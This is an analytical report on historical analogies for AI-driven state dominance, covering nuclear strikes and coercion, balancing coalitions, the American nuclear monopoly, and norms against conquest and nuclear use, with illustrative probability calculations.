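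Estimates of how long the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from months to years. An early, leaked report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. The director of the CIA said that Iran would need years to rebuild the destroyed facilities. In July 2025 the Pentagon estimated one to two years, probably closer to two. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. The Institute for Science and International Security, an independent American group, judged that the attacks had effectively destroyed Iran's enrichment programme but warned that stocks of enriched uranium remained.

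Much of this disagreement is about what Iran would be rebuilding. Restoring the whole industry takes far longer than running a few centrifuges. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs after further enrichment. Afterwards, inspectors could not confirm where it was. If that material survived and Iran had a small secret plant to enrich it further, it might be able to build a first bomb much sooner than it could restore the industry.

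Fuhrmann and Kreps expected this kind of trouble in 2012 because Iran had spread its facilities over many sites, might have secret ones, needed little foreign help and had the trained people to rebuild. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, likewise distinguishes an attack on an early research reactor from one on a state that is mastering every stage of nuclear fuel production. The attack on Osirak is therefore of little use for estimating the length of Iran's delay. An estimate for an attack on an AI project would also need to specify what the attack delays, because destroying data centres leaves the trained model intact if someone has kept a copy.

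### What a two-year delay is worth

A delay reduces the chance of dominance only if something can happen in the extra time to prevent it. Suppose a state is three years away from a decisive capability, and an attack would make it five. Suppose also that each year there is a fixed chance that a rival catches up or the states reach an agreement they can verify. The chance that the state gets there first is then the chance that neither happens in three years without the attack, or in five years with it.

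| Yearly chance of escape | State gets there first, no attack | State gets there first, after a two-year delay | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 90% | 4 points |
| 15% | 61% | 44% | 17 points |
| 40% | 22% | 8% | 14 points |

The same two-year delay makes a difference of four points or 17, depending on what rivals and diplomats can do in that time. The delay helps least when an escape is either very unlikely, because the delay then mostly postpones the outcome, or very likely, because the escape would probably have come in time anyway.

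The calculation so far assumes that an attack only delays the bomb, but it might also end negotiations. If the attack cut the yearly chance of an escape from 15 to 5 percent, the state would get the bomb before an escape 77 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent without an attack. With these numbers, the attack helps only if the yearly chance of an escape stays above about 9 percent.

The Osirak case suggests that an attack can also lead a state to seek the capability the attack was meant to prevent. If the yearly chance of escape stays at 15 percent and the state had only a 50 percent chance of seeking the capability, the risk without an attack is half of 61 percent, or 31 percent. If the attack raises the chance of seeking it to 90 percent, the risk rises to 40 percent despite the delay.

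The same arithmetic makes some failures in Sytsma's simulations look a little better. Where medium denial failed against a self-reinforcing lead, it still delayed the 100-fold gap by 0.9 years on average. If a leader is three years from that gap and the chance of escape is 15 percent a year, a delay of 0.9 years would lower the risk from 61 to 53 percent. Sytsma's count of prevented gaps doesn't include this benefit because nobody in his model can use the extra time.

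### When the target is the stronger state

| Target | Who applied pressure | Target's dependence on them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | United States | Very high: troops and nuclear protection | Signed the NPT in 1969 |
| South Korea | United States | Very high: troops, loans and trade | Cancelled the plutonium plant |
| Taiwan | United States | High: arms and trade | Stopped, resumed in secret, stopped again in 1988 |
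| Pakistan | United States | Considerable, but Washington needed its help after 1979 | Tested a bomb in 1998 |
| North Korea | United States and others | Low on the United States | Tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Iraq (1981) | Israel | None | Started a secret programme |

The United States was far stronger than any state on this list, and the three that gave way relied on it for their defence. If the United States led in AI, the states it protects would have to threaten it instead. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on them. Stopping deliveries would badly harm American AI companies. But Washington could respond by threatening to withdraw its protection from Taiwan and the Netherlands, as it once did to stop Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme.

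Suppose that this fear cuts the chance of a response from 0.5 to 0.2, and that a leader with other suppliers and large stocks would lose 15 instead of 60. With a detection chance of 0.8, the expected punishment falls from 24 to 2.4, well below the temptation of 20. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the success rate of pressure on South Korea or Taiwan can't simply be applied to the United States. China would be a different target, since it doesn't rely on American protection, and its dependence on foreign chip technology shrinks as it builds its own.

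The lessons from using force transfer even less well to AI, because Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack, whereas the United States and China both do. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) argues that a state must have high relative power as well as a motive if it is to get the bomb. It finds that the states that decide they need one are either very powerful or weak and without a firm security guarantee. An ally can offer a weak state that guarantee, but nobody is in a position to offer one to a superpower.

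According to Miller, sanctions on running programmes usually fail because the governments that start a programme have already taken the punishment into account. South Korea and Taiwan had not, and they gave way. Today's AI leaders likewise began before anyone credibly threatened them, so they were not selected for indifference to threats. The 14 percent figure might therefore be too low for a leader that really depended on others, though this argument rests mainly on whether a leader does.

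The nuclear record is a better guide to what threats can do to followers. A middle power that relies on American chips and troops is in much the same position as South Korea in 1975, and Washington could probably persuade it to drop its own AI project. China might do the same with states that rely on it. Coe argues that the superpowers cooperated to limit the spread of the bomb because each knew that if it armed its friends, the other would too, and both would lose influence. A similar understanding between the two AI leaders would, like the NPT, leave fewer countries able to check the winner.

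## Coalitions against leading powers and the American nuclear monopoly

No single ally could pressure the United States the way the United States once pressured South Korea, but several states acting together might. In Europe, great powers often combined against states with dominant armies. They combined much less often against states with dominant navies, and outside Europe such coalitions frequently failed. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union, helped by spies, broke the monopoly by itself rather than as part of a coalition.

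Balance-of-power theory holds that states resist any state that becomes too strong, so no state gains lasting control over the rest. Defense Priorities, an American foreign policy think tank, distinguishes internal balancing, in which states build up their own forces, from external balancing, in which they form alliances. Kenneth Waltz, the theory's best-known modern advocate, wrote that in international politics "success leads to failure", a line quoted in Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994). States that bandwagon do the opposite of balancing and join the leader, often for a share of the gains. The theory claims that coalitions form and that they work, but there is better evidence that they form.

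### Armies and navies

Hardly anyone had tested the first claim systematically before Levy and Thompson's *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000* (2002). It compared the great powers' military strength, measured mainly by army size, and checked whether other great powers allied against the strongest. In the version published in 2005, great powers tended to balance against the leader once it had about a third of the great powers' combined military strength. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) summarises the result as systematic balancing against land powers close to hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leaders.

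Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, then looked at leading sea powers such as Britain and the United States over the same five centuries and found that coalitions formed against them much less often. The more naval power the leader had, the fewer and smaller the coalitions were, and other states allied with the leader more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

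Sea powers can still be dangerous. *The Influence of Sea Power on Politics* (2020) found that states investing unusually heavily in navies were more likely to start disputes. Britain also conquered about a quarter of the world's land. Most of the people it conquered did not live in great powers, so a study of great-power alliances mostly leaves out their resistance.

For most of the race, a leader in AI might look more like a sea power than a land power. It would sell useful services and, as Davidson argues, could outgrow everyone else without invading anyone. The record of sea powers suggests that other states would be slow to ally against it and might compete for its favour instead.

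The probability these findings imply depends on whether we count by leader or by year. If a state leads for 50 years and faces a hostile coalition in ten of them, the rate is 100 percent per leader but 20 percent per year. A model of a ten-year AI race needs something closer to the yearly rate, although coalition years cluster and so aren't independent.

The evidence for balancing also depends on whether researchers count coalitions or what each state did each year. Between 1792 and 1815, seven successive coalitions fought France, and the last two defeated Napoleon. Yet Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, argue that states did not balance against him, although he threatened the international system at least as much as the Soviet Union later did. Austria, Prussia and Russia all spent years as his allies or stood aside while he fought others.

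### Where balancing failed

No state has ruled all of Europe since 1495, which fits balance-of-power theory, but Europe is also where scholars developed the theory. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, therefore examined ancient and non-European systems. The related book by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), *The Balance of Power in World History*, contains eight case studies, including Assyria, Rome, ancient India, China before its unification and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. These cases repeatedly ended in hegemony.

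States in these systems sometimes tried to balance against the leading power. In 853 BCE a coalition that included Damascus, Hamath and Israel fought the Assyrian king Shalmaneser III at Qarqar and seems to have halted his advance. The coalition dissolved about a decade later, and Assyria later conquered most of the region. In China, the state of Qin used bribes and separate deals to break up hostile alliances, and had conquered all six of its main rivals by 221 BCE.

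These cases refute the claim that hegemony always provokes successful balancing. They don't show how often balancing fails, because the eight cases are not a random sample. Kaufman and colleagues also counted decades across a larger set of systems and found that balanced and unbalanced distributions of power were about equally common. It may still be true that competition pushes states towards balancing without guaranteeing that a balance results. Political scientist Daniel Nexon defends the possibility of this weaker version of the theory in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*.

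Coalitions might form more easily when there are few players. Motin examined three historical systems with three great powers each and found that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest, but the alliances did not last. Two of the systems were Chinese, and in both a successor of one of the three states eventually ruled the whole country. Rome took over the third system, the kingdoms founded by Alexander the Great's generals. A coalition can therefore form as the theory predicts and still only delay dominance.

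### Why states don't combine in time

Free riding is the most familiar problem. Suppose a leader threatens five states, each of which values its independence at 100. Each state that joins a coalition raises everyone's chance of staying independent by ten percentage points, but gives up resources it values at 15. A state would gain only 10 by joining, so it stays out, even though the group as a whole would gain 50. If all five joined, each would gain 50 and give up 15. Proposals for middle powers to act together on AI face the same problem.

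The later states recognise a growing threat, the larger the coalition they need to match it. A leader with a third of all military strength can be matched by half of the remaining strength. Against a leader with 40 percent, two-thirds of the rest must join, and against one with 50 percent, everyone must. States often can't tell early which of several rising powers will become the threat, and a coalition against one may help another become dominant.

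Distance affects both problems. The leader's neighbours have the most to fear and can fight on the defensive, while distant states have to send forces abroad and would rather leave the fighting to the neighbours. A distant power may even seem like a useful ally. Around 200 BCE, several Greek states asked Rome for help against Macedon and the Seleucid empire, which were closer and seemed more dangerous. Rome defeated both and came to dominate Greece.

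Kaufman and colleagues add that once a leader starts to win, hegemony is more likely if the leader can govern what it conquers and use the new resources for further conquest. It is less likely if new powers keep entering the system from outside, as Russia and the United States did in Europe. AI might make a leader better at administering other countries, and a global system has no outside from which new great powers could enter.

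If other states don't form a coalition against a leading power, they may be unafraid of it, or they may see no hope of success. According to the theory of American "power preponderance", which *American power preponderance and the nuclear revolution* (2009) criticises, geography and the size of the American lead, rather than affection for the United States or fear of it, dissuade rivals from balancing. A model that treated a missing coalition as a sign of safety could be badly wrong about a leader that rivals already had no hope of catching.

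A selection effect also makes coalitions look worse than they are. Suppose ten weak leaders face no coalition and one becomes dominant, while ten strong leaders face coalitions and three become dominant. Coalitions then seem to raise the risk from 10 to 30 percent. But if six of the strong leaders would have become dominant unopposed, the coalitions lowered their risk from 60 to 30 percent. Levy and Thompson's finding that states mainly balance against the strongest land powers suggests that historical comparisons have this bias.

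### Four years with one nuclear power

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 and remained the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Its arsenal was small at first, according to declassified government figures.

| End of year | American bombs | Bombers equipped to carry them |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | About 30 |
| 1946 | 9 | About 30 |
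| 1947 | 13 | About 30 |
| 1948 | 50 | About 60 |
| 1949 | 170 | Rising quickly, to more than 250 by mid-1950 |

The United States kept its early atomic bombs in parts. Each bomb weighed about five tons, and a team of 39 people needed two days to assemble it. Most of the bombers would have had to fly from bases in Britain or elsewhere near the Soviet Union.

The Soviet Union had the stronger army in Europe. It cut its armed forces from more than 11 million people in 1945 to under 3 million by 1948, while the United States cut its own from about 12 million to 1.5 million. Western planners estimated that the Soviet army had 175 divisions and expected it to overrun most of Western Europe in a war. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista later argued that only about a third of those divisions were at full strength.

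Most other industrial countries did not balance against the United States. Canada and ten European countries joined it in founding NATO in April 1949, which fits Levy and Thompson's findings about sea powers. But even Britain, a close ally, wanted its own bomb. After Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, the British government secretly decided in January 1947 to build one, and it tested its first in 1952.

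The Soviet Union balanced internally, by building its own bomb. Stalin ordered an all-out programme in August 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had already given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely copied it. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the programme a year or two. The monopoly thus ended through the Soviet Union's own effort and the diffusion of American knowledge by theft, neither of which would appear in a model that included only alliances.

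### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

The Soviet Union replied that states should first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and it wanted to keep its veto. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its programme while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet proposal would have had the United States disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none,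 with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

Even a perfectly timed exchange would have left the United States with people who had built a bomb before, so the Americans could have rearmed first if the agreement had collapsed. A leader in AI would have a similar advantage after deleting a model, because its engineers would still know how to train another.

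The Baruch Plan is weak evidence that the United States was willing to give up its lead. Truman told Baruch that the country shouldn't throw away its gun until it was sure that others couldn't arm themselves, and a country risks little by making an offer that the other side is likely to refuse. The Soviet refusal is also weak evidence about whether better terms would have worked, since Stalin wanted a bomb whatever happened at the UN.

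### Why the United States held back

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Early in 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy the nuclear capacity of any country that wasn't a firm ally. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

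The simplest explanation for why none of this happened is that the United States had too few bombs. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. If the committee was right, the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, and we can learn little from the case about how a leader with such an advantage would behave.

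However, scarcity could restrain only people who knew about it, and few did because the size of the stockpile was so secret. According to an aide's diary, Truman guessed in October 1946 that the country had no more than half a dozen bombs and added that this was enough to win a war. By the Harmon committee's analysis, it was not enough, but because Truman thought it was, scarcity is a poor explanation of his restraint in 1946.

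The Soviet army gave Moscow a non-nuclear counter-threat. If the United States had attacked Soviet cities, it might have lost its friends in Europe. Evangelista's lower estimate of Soviet strength doesn't weaken this explanation much, because deterrence depended on what American leaders believed. The monopoly also gave the United States limited leverage. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year from June 1948, and Washington responded with an airlift. It also sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but these could not carry atomic bombs.

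Moral and domestic restraints are harder to measure. In July 1948 Truman privately told officials that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people. He refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had placed under a civilian commission. In 1950 the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he publicly supported preventive war. But in September 1948 Truman's National Security Council had adopted a policy requiring the military to be ready to use atomic weapons in a war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that interest in preventive action was more common in Washington than its public rejection suggests, particularly after 1949. Later experiments on whether Americans would approve of nuclear strikes test the moral restraint more directly.

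Officials may also have thought there was no hurry. Groves expected the monopoly to last up to 20 years. In July 1949 the CIA put the most likely date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953, and it repeated that estimate in September, after the Soviet test. George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) examines why the United States passed up its chance and considers complacency about time as one explanation. Even a planner with no scruples might have waited in 1949, since the United States would have more than 1,000 bombs by 1953.

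Complacency may help explain American restraint before the Soviet test, but it can't explain why Truman publicly rejected preventive war in September 1950. By then nobody in Washington could still believe in a long monopoly, and the United States still had a large lead. At the end of that year it had about 300 bombs, and the Soviet Union had perhaps five.

### Dividing the credit

The explanations didn't all apply at the same time, which offers some hope of separating them.

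| Explanation | 1946 | Early 1949 | 1953 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few bombs | Strong | Weaker | Gone |
| Expected a longer monopoly | Strong | Strong | Gone |
| Soviet army in Europe | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Soviet nuclear retaliation | None | None | Possible, especially against Europe |
| Moral and domestic restraint | Present | Present | Present |

By 1953 neither scarcity nor complacency applied, yet the United States still did not attack, so these were probably not the only restraints. But comparing 1953 with earlier years can't separate the effect of a counter-threat from that of a norm, because the Soviet army and American scruples were present throughout, and by 1953 the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons.

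The absence of an attack reveals little about how much the Soviet counter-threat mattered, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that scarcity, scruples and the Soviet army would each have independently stopped an attack, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The chance of an attack is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent. Without the Soviet army it would be 20 percent, so the counter-threat lowers the chance by 10 percentage points. If the probabilities for scarcity and scruples were only 0.2 each, the chance of an attack would be 32 percent with the Soviet army and 64 percent without it, so the same counter-threat would lower the chance by 32 percentage points.

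Restraint was likely in both stories, at 90 percent in the first and 68 percent in the second. Someone who initially thought them equally plausible should raise the probability of the first from 50 to 57 percent after learning that no attack took place. The observed outcome therefore hardly helps to choose between the stories, even though the effect of the counter-threat differs more than threefold between them.

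One case is also very weak evidence of how often a monopoly leads to dominance. Even if nineteen out of twenty monopolists became dominant, there would be a 5 percent chance that the only one observed did not. Counting 1945 to 1949 as four separate years of restraint would add little evidence, because the same country made the decision each year, with mostly the same leaders and the same rival.

Records of decisions would be better evidence of why the United States did not attack than the outcome alone. The most useful would be private minutes in which officials considered a specific plan for preventive war and gave their reasons for rejecting it, before they knew how events would turn out. Public speeches are weaker evidence, since a leader who feared losing Europe would rather talk about morality. Historians would also need to know how many bombs each participant thought the United States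 had. If an official believed that the arsenal was large enough and the Soviet army weak, but still opposed an attack, more of the restraint should be attributed to scruples.

Soviet records might show how many bombs Soviet intelligence thought the Americans had, and whether Stalin would have invaded Western Europe in reply to an attack or accepted an ultimatum. American papers can show whether the threat of invasion worked on Truman, but historians need Soviet ones to learn whether Stalin would have carried it out.

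## Norms against conquest and the use of nuclear weapons

We can't tell from the American nuclear monopoly how much of Truman's restraint came from scruples and how much from fear of the Soviet army, because both were present throughout. To separate the effect of a norm from that of fear, researchers need to compare two acts with similar consequences, only one of which breaks the norm. If states avoid the forbidden act but keep doing the permitted one, fear can't be the whole explanation. The history of conquest includes some rough pairs of this kind, and survey researchers have constructed more closely matched ones for nuclear weapons.

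### How often states disappear

Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, describes growing respect for the rule that states should not use force to change international borders. The share of territorial wars that ended with land changing hands fell from about 80 percent before 1945 to about 30 percent since then.

Those percentages cover only the wars that happened. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) instead counts "state deaths", in which a state formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, although there were about a third as many states as today. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently at some point.

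*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) found only four attempts to conquer a whole state since 1945. North Korea failed to take South Korea in 1950. North Vietnam took South Vietnam in 1975, Indonesia took East Timor the same year, and Iraq held Kuwait for seven months from August 1990. The table converts both counts into rough rates, assuming an average of 150 states in the later period.

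| | 1816–1945 | 1946–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| States in existence, on average | About 65 | About 150 |
| States lost | About 43 | 3 |
| Yearly chance of losing a given state | 0.5% | 0.03% |

At the earlier rate, the world would have lost about 58 states after 1945 instead of three. This comparison slightly overstates the decline, because the earlier count includes some peaceful mergers and the later one omits the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq. Fazal classes both occupations as violent state deaths, even though the United States claimed no territory. With them included, the later rate is still less than a tenth of the earlier one.

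Small seizures did not decline in the same way. China took several of the Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in 1974, and Argentina briefly took the Falklands in 1982. Altman concludes that the main change after 1945 was that states became less willing to attempt conquests likely to start a major war. The land taken in small seizures is often worth little. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that many of these seizures come from officers who want to advance their careers by being seen to take territory.

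### Four causes that arrived together

Nuclear weapons, American leadership, freer trade and the United Nations Charter's ban on using force against another state's territory all date from about 1945. Any of them could explain the fall in conquest. The timing doesn't help us choose among these explanations, but their other implications differ.

States have continued to overthrow foreign governments without annexing the countries. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978, and each installed a friendly regime while leaving the borders almost untouched. The norm against conquest explains this pattern better than nuclear weapons do, because fear of a large war should discourage both overthrow and annexation, which require much the same invasion. This comparison is an imperfect test, because a puppet government also takes fewer resources to run than a conquered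 province and may provoke less resistance.

The persistence of small seizures, however, suggests that many governments were calculating the risk of war. Taking an island breaks the rule against conquest just as taking a country does, but it is much less likely to start a major war. If governments had held back mainly because they believed in the rule, both kinds of seizure should have declined, but only large conquests became rare.

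Regional history offers another way to separate the causes. *Holding the World Together?* (Schultz, 2025) notes that Latin American states had settled most of their border disputes by the 1930s, before nuclear weapons and the post-war trading order. None of those settled borders came back into dispute during the Second World War. After independence, African governments agreed to keep the colonial borders without needing the United States to enforce the agreement. But the agreement also served their own interests, because most of them ruled several ethnic groups and feared that one border change would encourage separatists everywhere. This makes it hard to separate the norm's effect from the effect of those interests.

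The strongest statistical challenge comes from *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter by Douglas Lemke. In his book, *How States Die*, Lemke also counts "territorial contenders", which govern land and people but lack diplomatic recognition. Looking only at the developing world, he finds that state death became less likely after 1945 for territorial contenders but not for recognised states. The norm should have had the reverse effect, since it is supposed to protect recognised states. The earlier finding depends on including rich countries, which are also where nuclear weapons, American alliances and trade are concentrated. Lemke's comparison calls for some caution because colonial empires had absorbed much of the developing world before 1945, leaving fewer recognised states there to compare.

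Separate research supports the other causes. Schultz cites Carter and Abramson's finding that states make more territorial claims when the leading powers are weak or distracted, which fits an explanation based on American power. Markowitz and colleagues found that richer states and those less dependent on natural resources make fewer claims, which fits an economic explanation.

This evidence doesn't show what percentage of the fall in conquest the norm caused, but the effect of losing the norm depends on that share. If each of the four causes cut the rate of conquest by the same factor, each roughly halved it, since four cuts by a factor of 2.1 produce about a 20-fold fall. If the norm alone then collapsed, a world of 195 states would lose about one every nine years, compared with one every 19 or 20 years at the post-war rate. If the norm had caused the whole fall, its collapse would bring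 back a loss of about one state a year.

### Ukraine and the condition of the norm

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the first attempt in 32 years to conquer an entire recognised state. By itself, it is weak evidence about whether the norm has weakened. If such attempts come at random about once every 19 years, as they did between 1945 and 2021, the chance of going 32 years without one is only 19 percent, so another attempt was likely by 2022 even if the norm had not weakened.

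Other governments' responses are more informative. In March 2022, 141 countries voted at the United Nations to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In February 2025, only 93 supported a resolution that again named Russia as the aggressor, and the United States voted against it. The two texts were different, and some governments may have abstained in 2025 to help peace talks, so the drop of 48 votes isn't a reliable measure of declining support.

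RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025), an extract from a *Foreign Affairs* essay, says the norm against conquest, a foundation of the post-war order, is crumbling, and warns that recognising Russian gains would tempt others. According to the essay, the norm is dead when states stop invoking it or making excuses for breaking it. By that test it survives, but is weak. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law*, Hakimi says that doubts about American willingness to defend borders put the ban on annexation at systemic risk.

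Schultz is less worried. He estimates that 80 percent of neighbouring pairs of states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least 20 years ago. Only 7 percent, or 24 pairs, have an active dispute that has involved military force in the past two decades. He thinks these existing conflicts may get worse, but because new disputes are extremely rare after 20 years of peace, he considers a general return to fighting over settled borders the least likely outcome.

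One experiment he cites does suggest that violations can spread. Chinese respondents prompted to think about the invasion of Ukraine were more likely to say that force against Taiwan would be morally justified. Altman has not changed his view of the overall pattern, judging by the description of his new book, *Taking Territory*, in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

### The claim of a nuclear taboo

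No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo*, a 1999 article and a 2007 book, that deterrence can't fully explain this. The United States didn't use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam or, in 1991, against Iraq, though neither country had them. She traced American decisions in these wars and found officials who considered nuclear use wrong, or who expected the public and foreign governments to consider it wrong. She calls this shared belief a taboo and distinguishes it from the long record of non-use, which may be its effect.

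Nuclear weapons were often not very useful, so even a government with no scruples might have held back in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War. A group of scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1967 that using them in Vietnam would bring little military benefit and might invite retaliation from the Soviet Union or China. Colin Powell, the top American military officer in 1991, wrote in his memoir that a study had found it would take many small nuclear weapons to damage even one Iraqi division spread out in the desert.

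T. V. Paul, another political scientist, calls the non-use of nuclear weapons a tradition rather than a taboo. In his account, leaders hold back largely because they care about their reputation and the precedent they would set. Such leaders might still use nuclear weapons if the military benefit were large enough. Leaders who observe a taboo should be much less sensitive to that benefit, and this difference can be tested.

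### What Americans say they would accept

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tested it on about 750 Americans. Respondents read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria and the United States could destroy the laboratory with either conventional or nuclear missiles. The story gave the same civilian death toll for both. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, randomly assigned to each respondent.

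When both weapons were equally likely to work, 19 percent preferred the nuclear strike. If people had been indifferent between the two, about half would have chosen it, so there was some aversion to using nuclear weapons. But when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, just over half preferred it. Of every ten people who would have chosen conventional missiles at equal odds, about four switched. Even at equal odds, nearly half said they would approve if the government had already carried out a nuclear strike, more than the share who preferred one.

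Opponents of the nuclear strike mostly worried that it would set a precedent and lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This fear of consequences fits Paul's account of non-use as a tradition better than Tannenwald's account of it as a taboo.

In 2017 Sagan and Valentino published a harsher test, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, which surveyed about 780 Americans. In the scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the war stalls. The president can either march on Tehran and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb a major Iranian city to force a surrender. Sagan and Valentino varied the weapon and the number of Iranian civilians it would kill.

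| Air strike offered | Iranian civilians killed | Respondents preferring it to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |

The two strikes that kill 100,000 people come closest to isolating the norm, because they serve the same purpose and only one is nuclear. Support was about 12 points lower for the nuclear strike. With four groups of roughly equal size, the margin of error puts that gap between about 2 and 21 points, and the gap also includes practical worries such as fallout and precedent. Multiplying the deaths by 20 lowered support by only about 8 points, which psychologists might attribute to "psychic numbing", a weakening response to suffering as the numbers grow.

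In the fourth group, respondents could choose a diplomatic compromise that left Iran's Supreme Leader as a figurehead. About 40 percent still preferred the nuclear strike. Offering a compromise seems to have affected responses more than whether the strike was nuclear, though the compromise also avoided the American deaths expected in the invasion it replaced.

### Would leaders behave the same way?

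These surveys show that a president who ordered a nuclear strike might have a lot of public support, but not that a president would order one. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and leave out the politics, so they ran their own experiment before the 2016 election using Donald Trump's actual statements on nuclear weapons. Attitudes also shift with the arguments that respondents see in press reports, according to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account of Sagan and Valentino's work by CISAC, a Stanford research centre.

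The best evidence on how officials view using nuclear weapons comes from old war games. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly examined the records of 26 games that American officials and officers played between 1958 and 1972. Players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none, and seemed more averse to using them than the public is in surveys. Their main reasons were uncertainty about what would follow and the expected damage to America's reputation.

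Nobody dies in a game, and those players took part half a century ago, so today's officials may choose differently in a real war. The players' reasons are still useful. A leader's reputation suffers only if other people object to nuclear use, so the norm can restrain an official who doesn't share it. NSC-68, the American strategy paper of 1950, similarly predicted that although Americans would rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that it was just. A survey of Americans alone doesn't measure the effect of such objections abroad.

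It also means the norm could weaken without anyone changing their moral views. Small guided nuclear weapons might destroy a bunker and kill few civilians. That would remove most of the objection if it concerns the deaths or the weapons' poor military value, but not if people object to anything nuclear.

### Where a norm can lower the risk of dominance

In the accounting scheme introduced at the start, both norms mainly affect the third factor, the chance that a leader uses its lead. They do nothing to stop a lead from arising. Models that use Bostrom's or Sytsma's threshold fix the third factor at one, so the norms have no direct effect in them.

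These norms also cover only some of the ways a country could use a lead in AI. A country that outgrew the rest of the world, as Davidson describes, would not cross any border. Secretly sabotaging rivals' data centres would probably break those rivals' laws, but states have spied on and sabotaged each other for so long that a comparable norm against it is hard to find. An invader can also leave borders unchanged by installing obedient governments, as the Soviet Union did.

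Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader has a 50 percent chance of using its lead, made up of 10 points for conquest or nuclear attack and 40 for economic or covert methods. A norm that halves the 10 points lowers this factor from 0.5 to 0.45. With the other factors at their original values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the risk of dominance falls from 6 to 5.4 percent. If leaders who give up on conquest turn to covert methods instead, the risk stays at 6 percent. The norm would look successful in both cases if a study counted only conquests.

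Norms can also affect the fourth factor, the chance that nobody stops the leader, by helping other states agree on when to act. The United States used the norm against conquest to build its coalition against Iraq in 1990, when the violation was obvious and there was a border to restore. If a leader's share of world output rose from 55 to 60 percent in a year, other states would first have to agree that something was wrong.

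## The Washington naval treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention

States can agree to punish a violation only if they can detect it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which rivals could count, and governments mostly kept to the limits for more than a decade. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned weapons that a state could develop in an ordinary-looking laboratory, and the Soviet Union was already violating the ban when it signed.

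### A race in capital ships

In 1916 Congress committed the United States to building ten battleships and six battlecruisers, as the Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* recounts. Battlecruisers carried the same heavy guns as battleships but had less armour, which made them faster, and navies called both types capital ships. Japan's parliament authorised an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers in 1920, and Britain ordered four large battlecruisers in 1921.

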